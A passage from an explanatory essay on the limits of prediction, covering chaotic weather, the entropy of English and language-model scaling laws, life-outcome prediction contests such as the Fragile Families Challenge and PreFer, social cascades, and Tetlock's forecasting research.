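The two-week limit applies to forecasts of a particular state, such as where a storm will be at noon on a given day. Probabilities and averages can remain predictable for longer. Forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to judge how much to trust the forecast. Palmer explains that predictability varies with the state of the atmosphere, so the spread is small on some days and large on others. Disaster relief agencies now use these forecasts to send food, medicine and shelter before an extreme event, once its probability exceeds a preset threshold. Averaging the simulations cancels some of their random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study in which averaged forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

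Beyond the horizon, the best forecast is the long-run frequency. In the rain example, today's barometer reading helps a lot in predicting rain today and a little in predicting rain this week, but for a day two months away the forecaster should say 70% whatever the reading is. Similarly, nobody can predict which of the three disks a pinball will hit after its 20th bounce, but if it is still between them, the probability for each disk is very close to one third.

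Some parts of the climate system also change much more slowly than the weather. Garg and colleagues list sea surface temperatures, soil moisture, snow cover and a slow oscillation of winds in the stratosphere. Forecasters can use these to estimate the odds of a wet or warm month weeks or even seasons ahead, but not to predict which days will be wet.

Chaos sometimes makes even the averages unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this can happen. In some systems, the long-run frequencies change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. For example, a pinball table might have two separate chambers, with the ball ending up in one or the other after a few chaotic bounces. A physicist could work out the averages for each chamber, but couldn't predict which averages would apply to the next ball.

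## Predicting the next word, and the error that scaling cannot remove

Written English has no known equations like the ones weather forecasters use, so researchers estimate how predictable it is by having people or machines guess the next piece of a text and scoring the guesses. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did this with letters in 1951. Language models now do it with words and parts of words, and a well-known formula for how they improve includes a constant for the error that would remain however large they became. That constant is a much weaker limit on what the models could ever do than it appears to be.

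### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar text, made up of only the 26 letters and the space, one character at a time. The subject kept guessing each character until they got it right. In one sample of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times. Most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

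Shannon then imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could recover the text from a list of how many guesses each character took, by guessing at each position until she reached the listed number. The list therefore contains all the information in the text, and it takes few bits to store because most of the numbers are 1.

The list doesn't determine the entropy exactly, though. Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. Every character might be an 80–20 choice between two candidates, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per character. Or 60% of the characters might be certain and the rest a fair toss-up between two candidates, which produces the same guesses but an entropy of only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If $q_i$ is the share of characters that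 an ideal predictor finds on the $i$th guess, the entropy $F$ satisfies

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i .$$

When the subject could see the previous 100 characters, 80 out of 100 first guesses were right, and the bounds came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Someone who knew only how common each letter is would need 4.03 bits. The lower bound is guaranteed only for an ideal predictor, which the subject wasn't, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound still held. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon used only one subject. They repeated the experiment on a much larger scale through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

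More guesses can't close the gap between the bounds, so Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet instead. The subject divides her money among the 27 possible characters and receives 27 times the amount she bet on the correct one, so if she bet half her money on it, her capital grows 13.5-fold. We can calculate her average log loss from how fast her capital grows over a long text. This loss equals the entropy if her bets match the true probabilities, and otherwise overestimates it.

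### Language models as gamblers

A language model also makes bets of this kind. It divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce its average log loss on real text.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on Shannon's game. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss on web pages was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had taken his results to suggest that the entropy levels off at about that length. But the models' loss was still slowly falling at 10,000 characters, the longest context in the study, with no sign of a plateau. As the context grew, the models predicted a larger share of the tokens with near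 certainty.

The entropy per character of web text may therefore keep falling towards zero as the context grows, as Hilberg conjectured. The new results are consistent with this, although the decline is much slower than he estimated. They can't confirm it, because a curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters may level off later. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues don't know whether the plateau is due to the poems themselves or to the models' training data.

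*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that uncertainty falls with context at a similar rate across different types of model, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. Earlier pages of a document therefore work like the barometer in the rain example, and anyone who states a floor on the error has to specify how many of those pages the predictor may read.

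### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the loss is

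$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$. The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on a finite amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, which leaves $E$. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that $E$ should correspond to "the entropy of natural text".

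They used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of this size, the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}.$$

So scaling could remove only another 0.25 nats, or 13% of the loss. Halving that 0.25 nats would take about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text, and so roughly 90 times as much computing power.

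These numbers were less certain than they seemed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original charts. They refitted the same formula and got an $E$ of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even worse. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

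With the new numbers, the same model has a loss of 1.97 nats, of which scaling could remove 0.16. Correcting a fitting error reduced the estimated room for improvement by over a third. The practical advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter still holds after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds it robust. But the best balance between model size and data doesn't depend on $E$, so the advice could hold even if the estimate of $E$ were wrong.

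### What the fitted floor depends on

$E$ is an extrapolation to an infinitely large model trained on an infinite amount of text, so its value depends on which curve researchers fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to results from models trained on computer programs. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial value for $E$, while a newer formula called Farseer gave one close to zero.

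A formula that fits better doesn't necessarily settle where the floor is. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula and compares it with Chinchilla's on a large set of training runs. Its error was about a third of Chinchilla's when predicting somewhat larger models, but the two were about equally accurate for the most distant extrapolations. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating even further. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about the formula, the training and the fitting procedure can all change a study's conclusions.

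The number also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer's tokens are twice as long as another's, a model that predicts the text equally well will have about twice the loss per token. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies scaling laws to particle physics, notes that losses are comparable only between vocabularies of similar size. A model that gives every option the same probability has a loss of 4.8 bits per symbol with Shannon's 27 characters, but 16.6 bits with the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary of a model that Scheibner and colleagues used.

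Measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of this problem, because an ordinary English letter takes one byte whichever tokenizer is used. The loss still depends on the kind of text. Chinchilla's was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.68 on a collection of books and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. A training set with a larger share of code would have a lower floor, even though English would be no more predictable.

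*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives one of the newest estimates, a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from published models. The best model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, 7% above the floor. These figures are for predictions that use 512 bytes of context, about a long paragraph. Loss on web text keeps falling as context grows well beyond that length, so a model given more context might go below this floor.

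*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory. It equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor given the available context, and divides it into a part that better context could remove and a subjective part that would remain, neither of which changes with scaling. If a company needs an error below the subjective part, the paper recommends redefining the task.

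### Small differences in loss

Even if a model's prediction error is within a few per cent of the floor, its abilities may not be within a few per cent of the maximum.

DeepMind's older model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about as much computing power as Chinchilla. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 nats, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher. The average loss did not predict Chinchilla's higher score in conceptual physics (67%, compared with Gopher's 49%) or its lower score in college mathematics (32%, compared with 37%).

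One reason is that most tokens are easy or unimportant, and a few are very hard. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery in which the detective names the culprit. A model has to solve the case to predict the name. If there are five equally plausible suspects, a model that can't solve it has a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, on that token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the case would reduce the average loss by 0.000016 nats, which is nearly two thousand times smaller than the standard error of $E$.

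A model could therefore go from very bad to excellent at a rare, difficult task without any visible change in its average loss. Conversely, most of the remaining 0.16 or 0.25 nats might come from obscure names and spelling habits, and learning those wouldn't make a model much more capable. We can't tell from the total how much of it depends on reasoning.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

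*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can require more intelligence than producing it. This challenges the common expectation that language models would level off at human ability because they learn from human writing. The paper's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer can easily choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

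Suppose the primes have 300 digits each. The product determines them, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would have zero loss on them. But nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers of this size. A predictor that can't do it has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime, about the same as it would without the product, and can then find the second by division.

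If none of the models in a scaling study can factor the products, those 1,000 bits stay in the loss at every size, and the fitted curve includes them in $E$, the irreducible loss. A predictor with enough computing power to factor the products could remove them. The fitted $E$ may therefore be higher than the entropy of the text, even if researchers have chosen the right formula and have plenty of data.

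Yudkowsky also notes that writers may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He adds that a person can make a mistake without trying, but predicting exactly which mistake she will make requires a good understanding of how she thinks. His other examples are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about a particular day's events. These are weaker, because the result or event may not follow from anything the model has read. In that case, a more intelligent predictor could not predict it either, because it would lack the same observation.

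Yudkowsky also claims in the post that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that being a human also rewards ability beyond the human level, since a more intelligent person would do better at most of what people try to do. Yudkowsky accepted a more modest reading, that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular model will improve beyond that level, because a model can fail to learn an ability that its training rewards.

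### Training on results

One commenter thought the question was becoming less relevant because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the behavior that earns a reward more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward might depend on whether the final answer is correct.

The minimum loss on text prediction, $E$, doesn't limit this kind of training. A correct proof can begin with "Suppose", "Let" or "Assume", and a text predictor incurs some loss whenever it can't tell which word the author chose. A reward for correct proofs is the same for all three. Much of $E$ may come from arbitrary choices like this, which don't affect whether the problem is solved.

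AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, shows how far the two objectives can differ. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human data. It started with the rules, played against itself and became much stronger than any human. It might well do badly at predicting the moves in a game between two club players, because it would look for the best move while they often play a worse one. Its loss on human games would therefore be a very poor measure of its strength.

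Reinforcement learning has its own limits. It needs a reward that reflects what the developers want, and some successful attempts to learn from. If the outcome depends on a fair coin, no amount of practice helps. But these limits have to be worked out for each task and can't be derived from the entropy of English.

### Information for a predictor with limited computation

AlphaZero learned a great deal about chess through training. Yet its rules and training method fit into a short program, and by the usual measures in information theory, the trained network contains hardly any more information than that program. Finzi and colleagues argue that these measures fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that follows from the rules.

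They propose two measures for a predictor that has only a limited time $T$. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within that time. The best one, $P^*$, minimises the sum of its own length and its expected loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The expected loss of $P^*$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that looks random to this predictor. The length of $P^*$ in bits is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the predictor could learn from the data.

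For a practical predictor, the million-bit pseudorandom string from the earlier example has a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits. It has almost no epiplexity, because the best feasible program is a very short one that treats every bit as a coin toss. Although simple rules produced the string, a practical predictor can learn nothing from it. A string of a million 0s is low on both measures. Ordinary text has a good deal of randomness and a lot of structure, such as grammar, facts and the habits of particular authors.

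Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. The first row determines the last one, so the true conditional entropy is zero for every rule.

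The models' losses were nevertheless very different. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that travel and collide, the loss fell slowly. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Anyone who applied rule 30 for 48 steps would get every cell right, but someone who had only the loss curve would probably conclude that the data were random.

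Another experiment resembles the murder mystery. The models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with $h$ of the starting cells hidden. The process that generated the data used all the starting cells, just as a novelist writes knowing who did it, but the models had to infer the hidden ones from the part of the result they had already seen. Their loss eventually reached the theoretical minimum of $h$ bits, but the computing power needed grew exponentially with $h$, as if the models were testing every possible combination of hidden cells. A loss curve that has flattened may therefore fall again with enough additional computation.

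The order of the data also matters to a practical predictor. An unlimited predictor would get the same information from a pair of facts in either order. In the list of primes, a practical predictor would save nearly 1,000 bits per line if the primes came before their product, because multiplying is easy. Finzi and colleagues prove that such gaps exist for any predictor limited to polynomial time, provided that suitable functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

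They also trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the models had to work out which moves might have led to it. Models trained on the second format had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, yet after further training they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

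In measurements on real data, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information. It was highest for web text, lower for chess games and lowest for small images, where over 99% of the information was random detail in the pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. The explanation is plausible but far from established. They measured epiplexity using models with at most 160 million parameters, and their two methods typically give estimates that differ several-fold. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods require too much computation to provide a signal for training a model directly.

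With more computing power, a predictor can usually find more structure, and less of the data looks random to it. Finzi and colleagues found an exception with Rule 54. Models that predicted the final row directly had to learn more and more about how the patterns move and collide. Other models could write out the rows in between, much as current language models write out their reasoning before answering. With little computing power, these models did worse. Above a certain threshold, they suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule one step at a time.

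## Predicting how individual lives turn out

Sociologists who follow people from birth usually have data on only a few thousand lives, whereas developers can train a language model on trillions of words. In 2017, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict life outcomes from such records. The best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a model with four variables. Even the best possible predictions of people's lives may be poor, or the data may have been too limited, and later studies have tried to determine which explanation is right.

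### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also tested the children, visited their homes and questioned their teachers. The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, leaving out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

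The entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (self-reported perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families for training models and withheld the rest. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

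Scoring on held-out families matters because a flexible model can memorise the ones it has seen. Some entries fitted the training families almost perfectly, then did little better than a plain average on new ones. The organisers reported the results as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for a held-out family, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average among the training families. A perfect model scores 1. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared error is the Brier score, so the barometer in the rain example, which cut the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09, has an $R^2$ of 0.57.

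The best entries had an $R^2$ of 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for GPA. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means that the squared error was 19% lower than from predicting the average GPA for every child, but the typical error was only 10% lower. On a GPA scale from 1 to 4, the typical error fell from about 0.65 points to about 0.59.

The organisers compared these scores with a benchmark that a specialist had built from four variables. Three described the mother at the birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entry and better than many of the others.

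A low $R^2$ is harder to interpret when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, compared with 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training, which makes the scores for these outcomes hard to compare. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. A forecaster who knew every family's risk exactly would have an $R^2$ of only 0.03, but could still tell a housing charity which families were five times as likely as the others to be evicted.

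### Forty families, interviewed again

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said the results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Other possible explanations include that the survey measured the right things badly or covered too few families for anyone to learn the patterns.

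Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families again to look for the causes (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning entry had predicted, and the main interviewer didn't know which children these were.

They also divided the error into two parts. Call children *observationally identical* if all their recorded variables $X$ match. If $\hat{f}(X)$ is a model's prediction, then

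$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

Suppose that half of the children with a certain set of answers have a GPA of 2 and the other half have a GPA of 4. The best prediction for all of them is 3, which has a squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25. Of this, 1 is irreducible and 0.25 is learning error, the square of the distance between the model's prediction and the group's average. The two parts add up to the total because the children's deviations from their group's average cancel out.

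Irreducible error here combines chance with missing observations. The interviews turned up several ways in which it can arise:

- **Later events.** The winning entry predicted a GPA of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, who reported 1.50, according to Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*. Her father had died unexpectedly after the age-9 survey, and her mother had become depressed.
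- **Questions nobody asked.** Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04) although her mother was involved in illegal activities. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents lent her their address so that she could attend a better one.
- **Coarse answers.** Hennessey, whose GPA was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71, had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest of four options. In fact her mother fought with her, ignored her when she asked for help and sometimes threw her out of the house.

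Another problem is that a child's grades in one term may not reflect how well the child usually does. A boy called Charles did well at an online school except in the one term that the survey asked about, when he worked in the basement and often played video games. His GPA that term was 1.75. The model had predicted 3.15, which may have been close to his usual GPA. If half of the variation in one term's grades came from events peculiar to that term, a forecaster who knew exactly how well each child usually did would still have an $R^2$ of only 0.5. Averaging several terms would make the outcome easier to predict, as it does with the weather.

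We can't tell from these stories how much of the error each cause explains. The families already knew how things had turned out, and a story that makes sense of Bella's grades wouldn't necessarily have helped predict them, since other children lose a father and keep doing well at school. It is more informative that Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have improved the predictions much. If they are right, the missing causes are numerous and differ from child to child, which makes them hard to measure and learn from.

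### Why a failed contest can't prove a ceiling

Learning error could also be large. With 12,942 variables, there are at least $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations of answers, so hardly any two children have identical data, and a model has to estimate which differences matter. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers. The training set had 2,121 families, and nearly half of those had no recorded GPA.

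Suppose, as an extreme case, that grades followed an arbitrary rule based on 20 yes-or-no facts, all of them in the survey. The irreducible error would be zero. But like the rain forecaster's twenty instruments, these facts would have about a million possible combinations, and the training families would cover at most 0.2% of them. All 160 teams would fail on nearly every new child, and grades would look random. Real influences on grades are surely more regular than this, but we can't tell how much more from the contest results alone.

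A contest therefore gives only a lower bound on predictability. The best possible $R^2$ for GPA from these data is about 0.19 or more.

Salganik and colleagues found that the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, although their methods varied widely. Every team did badly on the same children, and averaging the entries barely helped. This makes it unlikely that the teams were just careless, but it doesn't show that better prediction is impossible. They all learned from the same few thousand families, so they would also have agreed if the real obstacle had been the size of the training set. Salganik and colleagues claim only practical limits in some settings.

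Researchers can use more data to tell the two explanations apart, but the kind of data matters. As in the rain example, adding more cases, here people, reduces only learning error. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can raise learning error. If the error stops falling as researchers add people, then falls again when they add a variable, that variable supplied information the old data lacked.

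### Millions of lives in the registers

The Nordic countries and the Netherlands keep detailed registers of their whole populations, which largely solves the problem of small samples. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer that processes a life as a sequence of events, such as a heart attack, a pay rise or a move to the countryside, much as a language model processes text. Its data came from Danish registers for 2008 to 2015. The model predicted early death and aspects of personality.

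*ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper on predicting heart disease, gives life2vec's score for predicting early death as 0.41 on C-MCC, a variant of the Matthews correlation. C-MCC measures how well yes-or-no predictions agree with the outcomes, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This score can't be compared directly with the scores of about 0.2 from the 2017 entries, because both the scales and the outcomes differ. Someone who knew only people's ages would do better than chance at predicting deaths.

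Newer papers report further gains. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts a language model to survey histories of about 65,000 people and outperforms traditional methods across 18 tasks. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) instead uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and finds them about as informative as genetic data or expert assessments, or more so. These results show that earlier predictions were below the limit, but not where the limit is.

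The closest successor to the Fragile Families Challenge is PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict from data up to 2020 who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Its design paper, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), contrasts "wide" survey data, which cover many topics, with "long" register data on the life courses of the whole population. Entrants had data on 987 people with known outcomes to learn from in the survey contest and about four million in the register contest. Births are also much easier to record accurately than a teenager's grades.

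Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report the results as $F_1$ scores. If $P$ is the share of predicted parents who really had a child (precision) and $R$ is the share of actual new parents whom the model identified (recall), then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an $F_1$ of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an $F_1$ of 0.59. Both were ordinary ensembles of decision trees. A life2vec-style transformer and a fine-tuned language model each had an $F_1$ of 0.57 on the registers.

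$F_1$ scores can't be compared with the $R^2$ values from 2020 either, partly because $F_1$ depends on how common the outcome is. A forecaster with no information can score above zero by predicting that everyone will have a child. Her recall is then 100%, and her precision equals the share of people who had one.

| Study | Outcome | Best score | Score without any information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | GPA at 15 | $R^2$ = 0.19 | 0 (average for everyone) |
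| life2vec | Early death | C-MCC = 0.41 | 0 (random guesses) |
| PreFer, registers | Child within three years | $F_1$ = 0.59 | 0.26 ("yes" for everyone) |
| PreFer, survey | Child within three years | $F_1$ = 0.76 | 0.36 ("yes" for everyone) |

The last column also casts doubt on one of the paper's comparisons. Sivak and colleagues note that the best models scored three times as high as a simple demographic baseline, which had an $F_1$ of 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. But the baseline scored lower than predicting a birth for everyone would have, because it predicted a birth only when the probability was above 50%. With a lower threshold, the baseline would probably have scored higher, and the best models' advantage would look smaller.

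### What four million people couldn't supply

The survey's advantage partly reflects its higher share of new parents, 22% compared with 15% in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues matched the shares, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model, which used data on a thousand people, had a smaller squared error than the register model, which used data on four million.

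The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64, and most contest entries failed to beat it. The better models did much worse without these answers, which supplied information that the tax and housing records lacked.

Sivak and colleagues also retrained the best models on samples of different sizes. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people, and the survey model very little beyond about 1,000. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. These results are good evidence that sample size was no longer the main obstacle.

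This evidence isn't conclusive, because a learning curve shows only what one method can learn. The language models in the cellular-automaton experiment made no progress on rule 30, although the data determined every answer. In PreFer, very different methods reached similar scores, which makes it less likely that they all missed a pattern of that sort. But the entries all date from 2024, and only 12 teams worked on the registers. The organisers had also withheld data on medical treatments and prescriptions, so the results are weak evidence of what someone with access to every Dutch record could predict.

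### Calculating the role of chance

Researchers can estimate part of the limit on predicting births without relying on anyone's predictions, because medicine provides rough probabilities for conception and miscarriage. A couple with a 5% chance of conceiving each month who start trying in January 2021 have about 27 months to conceive a child who will be born by the end of 2023. The chance that they fail in every month is $0.95^{27}$, or 25%. Another couple with the same chances may conceive in the first month.

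Sivak and colleagues simulated this for a whole population. They took the ages, partnerships and intentions of real survey respondents and assumed that everyone with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried continuously. The simulation randomly determined when they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whose contraception failed. A simple model given these three facts about each person predicted the simulated births. It scored 0.94 for a population like the survey's if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. For a population like the registers', the scores were 0.96 and 0.88.

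The best real survey model scored 0.76, well below the simulated ceiling. To reach that ceiling without losing precision, the model would have to identify between 83% and 99% of new parents instead of 66%. The best entries had gained 8 percentage points over all the rounds of the survey contest.

This ceiling is an estimate that depends on what the simulation treats as chance. Fertility tests could make some of that chance predictable, which would raise the ceiling. Sivak and colleagues think the ceiling is more likely too high, because their simulated people never change their minds or separate, and those without a partner in 2020 never have a child. But a real person who was single in 2020 might meet a partner in 2021 and have a baby in 2023. Nobody could have recorded that meeting in 2020, just as the age-9 survey could not have recorded the death of Bella's father.

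### Why some posts spread

Chance matters even more when people copy one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many people would pass on a Twitter post. Their best model explained less than half of the variance in that number. They also simulated posts spreading through a network, which let them control how much the predictor knew. High accuracy was possible only if the posts were almost equally appealing and the predictor knew their appeal exactly. Small errors in judging that appeal, or small differences between posts, considerably lowered the best possible accuracy.

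A simple calculation shows how outcomes can vary so much even when the predictor knows nearly everything. Suppose each person who posts or shares something prompts a random number of others to share it, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9. A post then has 10 sharers on average, counting its author, but the standard deviation is 30. About 41% of such posts get no shares, and a few get hundreds.

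Suppose these posts were mixed with an equal number of duller ones, which prompt 0.5 shares per person and end up with 2 sharers on average. A predictor who knew which kind each post was would have an $R^2$ of only 0.03, because the difference between the two averages is small compared with the variation within the groups. Predictions on the real Twitter can do better, partly because some authors have far more followers than others, and a predictor can see that in advance.

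These limits apply to predictions made before anyone has shared the post. If 100 people have just shared one of the more appealing posts, they and the people who share it after them will total about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 300. Relative to the size of the cascade, the uncertainty is a tenth of what it was at the start.

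## Forecasting world events

Researchers predicting births could learn from data on four million Dutch people, but each war or election happens only once, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from the public record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing how well people do this in the 1980s, and found that most experts do badly but a minority of forecasters are reliably good. Since 2024, AI systems have roughly caught up with that minority, but nobody knows how much more accurate forecasts could get.

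### Experts, simple rules and superforecasters

Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. Most of these experts barely beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, and did clearly worse than good statistical models. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it approached chance at about five years.

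The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes their thought experiment, in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao are female. If each sex was equally likely, there was a 7/8 chance that at least one would be female, and no one at the time could have observed the sex of the eggs. This is a good argument for a low ceiling on the accuracy of forecasts of the whole twentieth century, but it applies much less to forecasts of an election a few months away.

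The experts may also have done badly because they got too little feedback to improve. Sotala reproduces James Shanteau's list of occupations, in which weather forecasters perform well but intelligence analysts and stockbrokers don't. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, while an analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested this between 2011 and 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions that mostly resolved within a year, such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on 1 June 2012. Each year they named the most accurate 2% or so *superforecasters*. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of these people kept that status the following year, compared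 with the 2% or so expected if the rankings had been pure luck.

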